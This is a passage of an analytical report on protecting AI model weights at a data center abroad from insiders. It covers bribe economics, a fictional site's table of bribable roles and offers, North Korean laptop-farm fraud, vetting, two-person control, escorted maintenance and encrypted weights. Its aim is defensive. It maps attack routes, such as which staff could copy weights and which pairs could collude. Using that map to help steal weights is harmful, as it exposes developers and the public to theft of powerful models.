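Higher pay would also have been cheap. Doubling a wage of $600 a month for all 226 dismissed staff would have cost about $1.6 million a year. Coinbase paid out $311.2 million in 2025, enough to cover the raise for about 190 years. It is harder to say how large a bribe the raise would deter.

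Suppose a worker weighs an offer coldly and leaves conscience and prison aside. The bribe is worth taking if

bribe > (chance of getting caught) × (monthly pay above the next best job) × (months the worker expected to stay).

Suppose an agent earns $300 a month more than she could elsewhere, expects to stay three years and thinks she has a one-in-four chance of being caught. Her expected loss is 0.25 × $300 × 36, or $2,700, which the payment for 14 photographs would cover. Doubling her wage from $600 to $1,200 raises the monthly advantage to $900 and the expected loss to $8,100. She would then need to sell 41 photographs, about a fifth of what the plaintiffs say one agent took on her busiest days. The raise makes a single small bribe much less attractive, but it does little against a buyer who pays for every picture.

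A state that wants model weights could easily afford the difference. The same worker would need to earn about $111,000 a month more than in her next best job for a $1 million bribe not to be worth taking. Even if she were certain that the company would catch her, she would need nearly $28,000 a month more. No operator will pay technicians and guards that much. The threat of a criminal trial makes a bribe less attractive, but a state can offer to move the worker abroad before the police arrive.

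The formula assumes that everyone decides by financial calculation, which is unfair to most staff, since many people would refuse any sum. The best argument for decent wages is that a worker who is not in debt has less reason to listen to a first, small offer, and a site that keeps its staff longer has fewer newcomers to check and more people who would notice something odd. But pay cannot be the main protection. Linwei Ding already had a well-paid job at Google and was tempted by the prospect of running his own company.

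Coinbase responded mainly with other measures. Its *Notice of Data Breach* promised stronger monitoring at all locations, more spending on insider-threat detection and a new support hub in the United States. American agents cost more, but they are also within reach of American police, so even if the new hub had no insider breaches, that would not show whether higher wages were the reason.

### A role table for a fictional 100-megawatt site

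A hypothetical site runs one developer's model in a third country. It has 600 racks, each holding 72 accelerators and drawing about 130 kilowatts. Together they use 78 of the site's 100 megawatts, leaving 22 for cooling, storage and networking. If one copy of the model fills a rack, the halls contain up to 600 decrypted copies. The operator encrypts all storage and traffic and caps outgoing data, but the servers lack working confidential computing. Staff are allowed to carry tools and drives into the halls, and visiting engineers get administrator rights. The headcounts in the table are invented but plausible, and the last column lists what a buyer might try.

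| Role | People | Readable weights? | Way out? | Worst case | Possible request and offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 40 | No | Yes | Helps | Several months' pay to let in a visitor or ignore a bag |
| Power and cooling crews | 30 | No | No | Disrupts only | Cash or a political appeal to cause an outage |
| Hardware technicians | 30 | No, only encrypted disks | Yes | Helps | A fee per disk, or to plug in a device |
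| Network staff | 8 | No, traffic is encrypted | Yes | Helps | A large payment to lift the cap for one night |
| Administrators with a hall badge | 6 | Yes | Yes | Copies alone | A fortune, a senior job abroad, or threats to relatives |
| Remote administrators | 10 | Yes | No, because of the cap | Helps | The same, plus a partner on site |
| Key custodians | 4 | Key only | No | Helps | The same, or a false emergency that calls for a key |
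| Remote support | 24 | No | No | Helps, by resetting a login | A fee per reset, as in the Coinbase case |
| Vendor engineers | 30 | Yes, during a visit | Yes | Copies alone | A consulting contract, or cash for a diagnostic file |

The table lists 182 people, of whom 36 could copy the weights alone and 116 could help someone else copy them. An access list limited to the operator's administrators would include only 16 people. Vendor engineers make up 30 of the 36 who could act alone, so withholding administrator rights from visitors would reduce that number more than any other single change.

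The helpers could reach the weights by working in pairs. Any of the 30 technicians could supply a disk to any of the four key custodians, which makes 120 possible pairs. Any of the ten remote administrators could work with any of the eight network staff, which adds 80. Putting the key custodians out of a briber's reach would remove 120 of these pairs, while raising the guards' wages would remove none.

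## Checking who is hired by the operator and its subcontractors

Most people at a site abroad work for the operator, a labor agency or an equipment maker. The developer can vet them only if its contract with the operator gives it that right and the operator includes the same terms in its contracts with all its subcontractors.

### Proof of identity

The employer checks identity first because every later check relies on the person's name. The issuing state signs the data on a modern passport's chip, so a recruiter in any country can easily use a reader to confirm that nobody has altered the name or photograph, then compare the photograph with the person in the room. The signature can't show that the person holding the passport is the one who will do the work. Some host states also let employers query a national identity database, but it may hold little on an engineer who has just arrived in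 the country. Privacy law may limit how long the operator can keep fingerprints or face scans.

Impostors working for North Korea have beaten identity checks at hundreds of Western companies. The North Korean government places IT workers in remote jobs under false names and receives an estimated 85% to 90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The US Treasury put the scheme's proceeds at nearly $800 million for 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. An American company that hires one of these workers usually ships a laptop to a US address. A paid helper there keeps it online with other companies' laptops in a "laptop farm", and the worker controls it from China or elsewhere.

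Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops there, and she had shipped 49 other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a New Jersey group that used at least 80 stolen identities and kept hundreds of computers in its members' homes. One of the workers the group helped took export-controlled data from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

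| US case | Companies deceived | Revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | 311 | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison, July 2025 |
| Five guilty pleas in Georgia, Florida and Washington, D.C. | Over 136 | Over $2.2 million | Pleas announced November 2025 |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, Maryland | At least 13 | Over $970,000 | 15 months, December 2025 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months, April 2026 |
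| Indictment in Ohio (allegations) | Over 70 | About $3 million | 14 charged, two arrested, October 2026 |

These cases add up to about $28 million over several years, less than 4% of the Treasury's figure for 2024 alone, so prosecutors have probably reached only a small part of the scheme. Investigators keep finding more laptop farms. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states. In the raids of September 21–25, 2026 (dates from Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*), agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas, and the Justice Department (2026) counted about 187 seized devices. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the operation, expects it to have only a limited effect (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The FBI says the workers now spread their laptops over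 more farms, with fewer in each, so that they lose fewer in a raid.

### How impostors passed interviews and how companies caught them

KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognize security threats, held four video interviews with an applicant in 2024, ran a background check and compared his face with the photograph on his application. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that he passed with a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. The background check may well have been accurate about the man whose identity he had stolen.

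Other workers had a real person get hired in their place. Vong, an American with no college degree or programming experience, applied for a software job that required US citizenship. He showed the company's chief executive his own passport in an online interview, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The company assigned him to the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorized a government access card for him. A man in Shenyang, China, then used Vong's credentials to do the work for about four months. That man was probably North Korean, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*.

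In the Georgia case, two Americans took drug tests for workers overseas, and one of them, a serving soldier, earned at least $51,397 from the scheme (Justice Department). The FBI says that paid helpers now also appear in interviews and submit fingerprints. An employer can therefore receive a clean fingerprint check for someone who will never do the job.

Impostors can also fail many interviews and keep applying. Okta, which sells login software, linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies up to mid-2025, or about 50 interviews per identity (*North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*). About 27% of the targeted organizations were outside the United States, according to The Record, so an operator abroad should expect such applicants too.

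Companies caught some fake applicants before hiring them. The hiring team at Nisos, a security firm, noticed small inconsistencies in an application for a lead AI architect's job in June 2025 and traced the applicant to a laptop farm in the United States (Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*). Another company gave a suspicious candidate a second video interview, and he looked like a different person. He dropped the call and came back with a more convincing fake face, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates*.

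KnowBe4 noticed its impostor only through suspicious activity after he had started work. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* describes a worker who normally logged in from China and set off an alarm on August 21 by logging in from an unknown device in Missouri. His employer had cut off his access by August 25. Four days would be far too long at a site that stores model weights, because an insider can copy them out within hours.

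The FBI recommends layered checks throughout employment because no single sign is reliable, and it warns that aggressive screening will hurt honest applicants. Suppose 500 people apply for remote support jobs and five are impostors. A warning sign shown by 90% of impostors and 5% of honest applicants would flag four or five impostors and about 25 honest people. If the employer flags only applicants who show two such signs, it flags about four impostors and one honest applicant. This result holds only if the signs are independent, and a helper who takes the interview in an impostor's place can remove several signs at once.

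A data center has an advantage over these companies because its guards and technicians have to turn up in person. At the fictional 100-megawatt site, the laptop-farm method could work only for the ten remote administrators and the 24 remote support staff. The operator could require these workers to collect their login devices in person, then check that the same people appear on later video calls. A vendor may send a substitute when an engineer is ill, so guards at the gate need to check that the person who arrives is the one the vendor vetted.

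### Employment history and India's registry

A recruiter in a third country can usually confirm that a former employer existed and when the applicant worked there, provided the recruiter looks up the employer's phone number instead of taking it from the résumé. Many former employers won't explain why someone left, because they fear a lawsuit or because privacy law requires the applicant's consent.

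Impostors can also fake a work history or recommend one another. The New Jersey group set up three companies with no employees or operations so that its members would appear to work for real businesses. According to a US indictment, a Serbian company hired a North Korean under the name "Bryan Cho" in 2021 and later, on his recommendation, hired his teammate under the name "Peter Xiao". The two men had traveled to the United Arab Emirates on North Korean papers and worked there together.

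India's IT industry tried to build one trustworthy record for each worker. Its trade association, Nasscom, launched the National Skills Registry in January 2006, the year after the Mphasis fraud, to counter fake résumés, according to DNA. Companies had no standard way to check backgrounds, and each new employer had to start again (National Skills Registry's *NSR Context*). A registered worker has a permanent profile tied to Aadhaar, India's national identity system, or to a video check. Employers can then pay to check only the items not already verified (National Skills Registry's *NSR Process Flows*).

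Companies were slow to join the registry. Nasscom wanted 500,000 registrations by March 2008 but did not reach that number until mid-2009. By February 2010 the registry held 593,000 people, or 27% of the industry's 2.2 million workers. Punit reports in *NSR registers half of directly-employed IT workforce* that it had 1.5 million by 2014, almost half of the 3.1 million then directly employed. The Hindu reported that only about 150 of Nasscom's more than 1,700 member companies had joined by then. Most large and mid-sized companies required new staff to register, so the companies that had not joined were probably small, and small companies are also the most likely to supply a few workers for another company's contract.

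The number of registrations doesn't show that the registry reduced fraud. For that, Nasscom would have to compare false résumés or thefts among registered and unregistered workers, and these figures don't. The registry records only facts that a checker can verify, such as dates and job titles, and an employer sees a profile only if the worker authorizes it (National Skills Registry). These rules protect workers from unfounded blacklisting, but they also mean that a call-center agent dismissed on suspicion of theft could look the same as one who left for a better job.

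For a site that stores model weights, the most relevant part of the plan was a separate database of the drivers, caterers, guards and cleaners whom outside agencies supplied to outsourcing firms. Nasscom intended to make it mandatory, according to CIOL's *NASSCOM launches National Skills Registry*. The registry's own undated total of 1.11 million counts "professionals" (National Skills Registry), so it doesn't show how many guards or cleaners joined.

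### Staffing firms and hidden subcontractors

A supplier's assurance that it has checked its staff can be part of the fraud. Erick Prince, one of the five who pleaded guilty in November 2025, supplied "certified" IT workers to American companies through his firm Taggcar, knowing they were abroad and using false identities. Prosecutors say the wider scheme placed workers at more than 64 companies. North Koreans commonly get into companies through contract IT work, according to the FBI (2025). Vong also reached the aviation agency through a contractor.

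The FBI says the impostors also increasingly subcontract, winning a job and then paying freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, a fraction of the salary to do it. The freelancer may be honest and not know who is paying him, but he can reach a company's systems without anyone there knowing he exists. The document-imaging employee who brought in a young relative to help created the same problem without meaning any harm.

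The developer can ask the operator to name every firm and person with access, and to allow no substitutes without approval. The developer should also be able to repeat a supplier's checks itself and, without notice, compare the people on a shift with the approved list. Labor law limits this control, because in many countries a client that directs a contractor's staff too closely risks becoming their legal employer. The developer lowers this risk if it keeps the right to refuse someone access but leaves discipline and dismissal to the contractor.

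### Criminal and financial records

Many states issue a police certificate that lists a person's convictions in that country but not elsewhere. This limit matters in the Gulf states, where most private-sector workers are foreigners. A guard who grew up in Nepal and worked in Qatar before moving to Abu Dhabi would need a certificate from each country, and the operator would have to judge whether each one is genuine. Some host states also restrict criminal-record checks. In the European Union, an employer may process criminal-record data only under official supervision or where a law specifically allows it.

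A person can also have a clean certificate because a former employer dismissed them quietly, or because they have not stolen anything yet.

Debt is useful to know about, since the FBI says North Korean recruiters look for Americans under financial stress. Credit agencies in a third country may record bank loans, but they will miss money that a migrant worker borrowed from relatives or a village lender to pay a recruiter. Rejecting everyone in debt would punish the poorest applicants and lead others to hide what they owe. An operator would do better to pay the recruitment fees itself and offer staff emergency loans, which would relieve some of the financial pressure and give people a reason to disclose their debts.

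### Foreign ties and nationality

A private employer can ask applicants about other citizenships, past government work, outside business interests and close relatives abroad. It can check sanctions lists and company registers but not intelligence files, so it has to trust most of the answers. Company registers deserve more attention than they usually get. Linwei Ding was founding a company in China while he worked at Google, and a search for outside businesses in 2023 might have found the company.

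Some employers would prefer a simpler rule that excludes citizens of certain countries, on the grounds that a state has more power over its own citizens, particularly if their families still live there. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work. A rule covering China would have excluded Ding, a Chinese citizen.

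But it would have missed most of the others. Of the nine people in the table who were convicted or pleaded guilty, eight are Americans and one is Ukrainian, partly because the workers themselves are mostly beyond the reach of American police. Even so, the scheme depended on people who would pass a citizenship check, and Vong passed one with a genuine passport. US sanctions already ban hiring North Koreans, but the impostors usually claimed to be American, so a ban works only if the identity check exposes them. The bribed Coinbase agents in Indore were ordinary local hires.

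Excluding applicants by national origin or citizenship is also unfair to the many people it would reject for something they can't change. US law generally forbids employers to do this unless a law or government contract requires it, although the host state's law will govern most hiring at a site abroad. Informal filters are worse. The FBI warns that filtering out names associated with the scheme is unreliable, blocks qualified applicants and can harm victims of identity theft. Accents are no more reliable, since "everyone's from somewhere else in Silicon Valley", as the chief operating officer of a San Francisco AI start-up that hired a suspected North Korean told The Korea Daily (*Stolen IDs and laptop farms*).

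It is fairer to ask every applicant for a sensitive post the same questions about family, money and obligations, whatever their nationality. Someone whose parents live within reach of a hostile state could still do a job that gives no access to the decrypted weights or the keys. This approach still disadvantages some people because of where their relatives live, but it takes account of their circumstances and the post.

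### What a government clearance adds

A government can check sources that an employer cannot. An investigator for a US security clearance can search intelligence and police files and interview neighbors and former colleagues. Lying to the investigator is a crime, and anyone granted a clearance must report foreign contacts afterwards.

There is some evidence that official vetting helps. North Korean workers in Chapman's scheme tried to get hired at two US government agencies and generally failed. Сизов (2026), in *ФБР стверджує, що північнокорейський віддалений ІТ-співробітник працював на урядове агентство США*, credits strict vetting and clearance checks with largely keeping such workers out of government. But Vong still got his access card, and in August 2026 Alger reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that another federal agency had hired a North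 Korean remote worker.

At a site abroad, the security clearance would usually have to come from the host state, because the United States generally clears only its own citizens. The lapsed US export rule on AI chips included vetting requirements, but no company can require a foreign security service to share its files. A host state's clearance helps protect the developer against criminals and other countries' spies, but not against the host state itself. Through the process, the host state's security service would learn which employees can access the weights and what debts or secrets they have. The host state would also have little information about an applicant who arrived from another country a year ago.

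### Recruitment after hiring and orders from the host state

Vetting people when they are hired does little to predict what they will do later, as Ding's case showed. The alleged North Korean team in the Emirates also waited before stealing. "Bryan Cho" took about $175,000 in virtual currency from the Serbian company nine months after it hired him, and a colleague took about $740,000 from an Atlanta company after fifteen months.

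Periodic re-checks help detect slow changes, such as growing debts, a criminal charge or a new outside business, but they rarely catch a quick theft. If an insider acts within 30 days of recruitment, a yearly check has about an 8% chance of falling in that period, and a quarterly check about 33%. Even a check during that period may find nothing, because a promise of money abroad leaves no record. Labor law may also require a specific reason for each new search, so the operator should agree on the schedule and the legal basis before anyone starts work.

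Vetting helps even less when the host state compels staff to act. The engineers whom soldiers held at gunpoint in Myanmar's data centers could all have passed every check. Elsewhere the demand may come as a lawful order that forbids the recipient to tell anyone, and a careful background check would count a technician's willingness to obey such an order in his favor. Democracies have such powers too. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, for example, lets ministers serve secret notices on telecommunications companies.

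Sending the developer's own employees would change less than it seems. They would be under the same police and courts while in the country, though their own government would have more reason to protest if they were detained. The host government could also order a hardware technician and a key custodian at the fictional site to cooperate on the same afternoon, whereas a briber would have to win over both without either reporting the offer.

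## Limiting and supervising the access that staff and vendors have

Vetting cannot show who will take a bribe next year, so the operator also has to limit what each person can do at the site. The first step is to reduce the number of people with access, because later controls all cost less and work better with fewer people to watch. The operator can then set end dates for access, require two people for sensitive actions, record what staff do, supervise remote support and escort visiting engineers.

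### Fewer people with access

Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the access their job requires, and only while they need it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats this as the first line of defense for weights. Training a large model takes many teams, and many of their members end up with access, so the paper proposes that researchers work through controlled interfaces and that few people be able to reach the weights on their own. This should be easier at a site that only runs a model.

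The British telecoms company TalkTalk gave a contractor far more access than the work required. In 2004 it gave Wipro, an Indian IT services company that handled complaints and network faults, access to a web portal containing customer data, according to the law firm RPC's *ICO issues TalkTalk monetary penalty notice for £100,000* (2017). Forty Wipro employees could search the records of between 25,000 and 50,000 customers. They could log in from any device with an internet connection, view 500 records at a time and export them, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. They could also use wildcard searches, such as "A*" to find every surname beginning with A.

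In September 2014 TalkTalk customers began complaining about callers who posed as technical support and quoted their addresses and account numbers. TalkTalk found that someone had used three Wipro accounts to look up as many as 21,000 customers unlawfully. In January 2016 it said that police had arrested three Wipro employees (Infosecurity Magazine). The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TalkTalk £100,000 in August 2017, less than £5 per affected customer. The regulator found that the staff's access was unjustifiably wide and that TalkTalk should have blocked unknown devices and bulk searches. It found no direct evidence that the scam callers had used the Wipro data, according to Commsrisk's *Big Fine for TalkTalk Data Protection Failure*.

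A login that works from any device may also have helped the outsiders who reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They belonged to a private online forum and got in on the day of the model's limited release, using the credentials of a member who worked for an evaluation contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg, which broke the story, saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune adds that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that leaked in a hack of the AI training start-up Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems but did not confirm that the access had taken place. It said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor. If the developer accepts logins only from devices it has issued, a contractor cannot share access by passing on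 a password.

The benefit of a shorter access list is easy to calculate under a simple assumption. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of turning corrupt in any given year. Nobody knows the real figure, since the published cases give no rate. If people turn independently of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance is 39.5% for 50 people and 9.6% for ten. At the fictional 100-megawatt site, 36 people could each copy the weights without help, so the chance is 30.4%. Taking administrator rights away from the 30 vendor engineers leaves six such people and lowers the chance to 5.9%.

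The risk also grows the longer people keep their access. Ten people with access for five years pose the same risk as 50 people with access for one year, so the chance that at least one turns malicious is again 39.5%.

### Rights that expire

TalkTalk gave Wipro its access in 2004, and the misuse happened in 2014. With an end date on that access, someone at TalkTalk would have had to decide again, perhaps every year, whether 40 people at Wipro still needed to search the whole portal. Contractors in the CERT cases likewise got in through accounts that nobody had closed after they left.

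Under a stricter version of this control, nobody has permanent administrator rights. An engineer who needs to repair a server requests access to that server alone, describes the fault, estimates how many hours the job will take, and waits for a colleague to approve the request. The login stops working when the time is up. If a vendor engineer makes 12 four-hour visits a year, the login works for 48 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.5% of the time, so a criminal who buys the password usually can't use it.

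Expiry does much less against a corrupt engineer, who can wait for the next visit. A four-hour visit is long enough to copy the illustrative 2-terabyte file seven times. The operator can prevent this by taking the faulty rack out of service before the engineer arrives, clearing the accelerators' memory and disconnecting the rack from the storage that holds the weights. With 600 racks, each rack under repair reduces the site's capacity by about 0.2%. Some faults appear only when a machine is busy, but the engineer can try to reproduce them by running a model whose weights are already public.

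### Two people for sensitive actions

Two-person control is a rule that a sensitive action needs two authorized people. If a thief needs two of the ten people with access, the chance that enough of them turn corrupt in a year falls from 9.6% to 0.4%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − (10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.004.

Two-person control protects much less when many people have access. Among 50 people, the chance that at least two turn against the operator is 8.9%, almost the same as the chance that at least one of ten does. An operator that adopts two-person control but keeps its 50 administrators therefore reduces its risk about as much as it would by cutting the list to ten without the rule.

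Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard calls for two people to approve operations on protected weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It also calls for technology to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a secret so that each person holds only part of it. A written rule alone is weaker because a tired or friendly colleague can sign a form without reading it.

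Exceptions can also make the two-person rule ineffective. The claims processor in the CERT study avoided a second approval by using expedited claims. Data center staff face similar pressure to hurry during an outage, when every minute costs money and the second approver may be asleep. Firefighters can't wait for a second approval before entering. The emergency procedure should therefore let one person shut machines down and open doors, but never export data or release a key.

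### When colleagues collude

The 0.4% figure holds only if people turn corrupt independently of one another. But one corrupt employee may recruit another, as an agent at TaskUs allegedly did. If a corrupt insider succeeded in recruiting a colleague half the time, the chance that at least two of the ten are corrupt would rise to about 5%.

A single source of pressure can also affect several people at once. If the host state has a 2% chance in any year of ordering the whole team to cooperate, that risk alone is nearly five times as large as 0.4%. A labor agency that supplies both approvers creates a similar problem, because one dishonest manager there can choose them both.

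The US government's catalog of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, on which Thiergart and colleagues build their draft, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. If a computer randomly pairs the ten people for each shift, two conspirators have a one-in-nine chance of working together on any particular night, which makes it hard to plan a theft for a fixed date. But over 20 shifts they have about a 91% chance of working together at least once, so they will usually get an opportunity if they wait, or sooner if they can swap shifts.

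Two-person approval works better when the approvers have little in common. One could work for the operator and the other for the developer, with different managers and no shared housing or staffing agency. To protect against an order from the host state, the second approver should be in another country, where the host state's police cannot force them to sign. That person must be able to refuse without losing their job when the operator complains about a delay.

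### Recorded sessions

A recording can help investigators and may deter a worker who knows about it, but it does not stop a theft alone. Clorox, the American cleaning products maker, has recordings of the phone calls that it blames for a 2023 cyberattack. It is suing Cognizant, the IT services company that ran its employee help desk, for $380 million.

Cognizant handled password resets for Clorox from 2013 to 2023. Its agents had to verify callers through a Clorox system called MyID and notify the relevant people after each reset, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*. Clorox says that in August 2023 a criminal phoned twice in one day and neither agent checked who was calling. In one of the partial transcripts in the complaint, the caller says he has no password and the agent offers to provide it (Insurance Journal's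 *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025)). The caller posed as the same employee both times, and on the second call he said he was having trouble with remote access and got the agent to reset his Okta password, according to Business Today (2025). Clorox puts its cleanup costs at more than $49 million and attributes most of the remaining loss to sales it missed while shipments were disrupted.

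Clorox alleges in its complaint that Cognizant is "on tape handing over the keys" (Security Boulevard, *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit*, 2025). Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and calls Clorox's own security "inept" (Cyber Daily). In March 2026 a California judge dismissed the claim that Cognizant had intentionally misrepresented its work but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, 2026). Other claims in the original suit include breach of contract and gross negligence (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). No court has yet decided who was responsible.

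If Clorox's account is right, the contract and the agents' instructions required an identity check, but an agent could reset a password without doing one. A safer system would keep the reset function locked until the caller had passed the check and a colleague had called the employee back on a number already on file. At the fictional site, this would make it much harder to exploit the 24 remote support workers.

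Recordings also work better against repeated theft than against a single theft. If reviewers watch a random tenth of all sessions and recognize any theft they see, a call-center agent who steals in 50 sessions has about a 0.5% chance of going undetected, while someone who copies the weights in one session has a 90% chance.

A site that stores weights therefore needs limits that take effect during the session. For example, software could cut the connection once a session has sent out one gigabyte, which is 0.05% of the illustrative file. The operator should also send the recordings to the developer while staff are working, so that an administrator can't delete the evidence afterwards. The recordings need protection too, since a video of an administrator's screen may show a password or an encryption key.

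### Remote support with a supervisor who cannot judge it

In 2025 the US news outlet ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The systems held data just below the "classified" level, including material that directly supports military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. A former Microsoft program manager, Indy Crowley, told ProPublica that hiring US citizens to run the whole service would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead used "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances who worked as go-betweens for the foreign engineers.

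When a system needed attention, an engineer in China filed an online request and an escort in the United States accepted it. On a video call, the engineer briefly described the job, such as a firewall update, and sent the commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the government's system. An escort at Insight Global, one of the contractors, said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges every month.

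Insight Global advertised the escort job at $18 an hour and up. Applicants needed a security clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have", so many escorts could not tell whether a command was safe. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious. The anonymous escort said they could also miss an update that secretly let an outsider into the network, and expected someone to catch it, though perhaps only after it had done damage.

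Erickson said the escorts' main job was to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data. He said having an escort "just allows for there to be a recording and a witness". The US standards body NIST had set a stricter rule for maintenance inside restricted offices, where uncleared workers need an escort who is also technically qualified.

Microsoft says its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, considers the remaining risk minimal because of audit logs and other safeguards. ProPublica did not report any attack through this route, and said it would be difficult to know whether one had happened. But the lack of direct access offers little protection if the escort pastes in whatever the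 engineer sends. The safeguards Nair describes could still catch a bad command, but Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox works, so outsiders can't judge how often it would.

Tom Schiller, who had worked briefly for Insight Global, had already complained about the problem to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. An inspector general's office interviewed him and three others, then closed the case and referred it to management. The escort at Insight Global also reports having warned Microsoft repeatedly over several years. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained contained no reference to foreign engineers or operations in China.

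After the story appeared, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain the department's systems (ProPublica). Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the department planned an audit. In September 2025 the department banned IT vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its cloud for other US agencies, and declined to say whether it would keep using escorts (ProPublica).

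The ban is narrower than Hegseth's statement because it applies to China rather than to all foreign countries. It also does not address the escorts' lack of skill. A bribed engineer in a permitted country could send the same malicious script to the same escort, and the new maintenance record would help mainly after the damage was done.

Remote support for a data center in a third country could easily work the same way. The specialists who understand the accelerators may be in several countries, while a local technician enters their commands. The technician needs enough skill to question a command and enough authority to refuse it. Insight Global supplied escorts to the company whose engineers the escorts supervised, so neither company had much reason to slow the work down. At a site abroad, the developer should pay the escort and hear directly about any session the escort stops.

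The site can also rely less on the escort's judgment. Thiergart and colleagues would let machines with access to the weights run only tested, cryptographically signed software, and would ban interactive coding on them. Under such a rule, an engineer submits "fix_servers.sh" days in advance, specialists read and test it, and the machine will not run an altered version. The escort then only has to start the approved script. This slows repairs, and it doesn't work for a fault that nobody has a script for. In that case the operator can unload the model before the repair, as it would for a vendor's visit.

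### Escorted maintenance

The insurer Royal & Sun Alliance lost a storage device in 2015 because it did not supervise people in a server room. According to PwC's *Enforcement Tracker 2017*, a member of staff or a contractor took the device between May 18 and July 30, and the company never found out who. Forty staff and contractors could enter the room unaccompanied with a card and a key, and some had no essential reason to be there. The company had no cameras in the room, did not monitor who went in, and did not routinely check whether the device was still online. The device had a password but was not encrypted, and it held the names, addresses and bank details of 59,592 customers, and names and card numbers for 20,000. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the company £150,000.

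The company could only narrow the time of the theft down to a 73-day period. A thief with a copy of the weights would have had plenty of time to move them to another country and start using them. An automatic alarm when a disk goes offline would have cost little and could have shown when the theft happened to within minutes.

The SL5 draft is much stricter about rooms that house protected weights. At least two fully vetted staff must be present at all times. One of them must continuously escort anyone else who enters, including vendors, while the site logs what they do. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, which lets the site check each person and stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

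Escorting vendors is fairly cheap. If each of the 600 racks at the fictional site needs one four-hour visit a year, the escorts work 2,400 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Skilled escorts at $60 an hour would cost $144,000 a year, about $100,000 more than escorts at $18 an hour. A developer that spent many millions training a model has no good reason to choose the lower-paid escorts.

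Keeping two people in the room around the clock makes it harder to keep the access list short. One post takes about five people to staff, so two posts need ten, and a site with eight halls would need 80 people with unescorted access. Assuming each person has a 1% chance of turning corrupt in a year, the chance that at least two do is about 19% among 80 people, compared with 0.4% among ten. The operator could avoid this by leaving the halls locked and empty, with motion sensors running, and sending in a pair from a small team only when something needs repair. For protected material that is not locked away, the draft calls for guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes. By then, an intruder copying at one gigabyte per second would have about 15% of the illustrative file.

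## Keeping the weights encrypted and the keys outside the host country

Staff can run a model without reading its weights, so a data center can protect the weights in a way that a call center cannot protect customer data. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the host (the server and whoever administers it) can run the service but cannot read the model or the users' requests.

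The design relies on confidential computing, which shields a part of the memory called an enclave. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI among the companies already using the technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

### From the encrypted file to protected memory

The developer encrypts the weights before sending them abroad and keeps the key in its home country. It also builds the program that will load and run the model, and records the program's measurement, a short number computed from its files that changes if anyone alters them.

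At the site, the operator loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware measures what was actually loaded. The developer's key service, a system in its home country that stores the key and controls access to it, then sends a random number. The hardware replies with an attestation, a signed report containing the measurement, the state of the processor and accelerators, and the random number. Each number is used only once, so nobody can reuse a report from an earlier, untampered startup.

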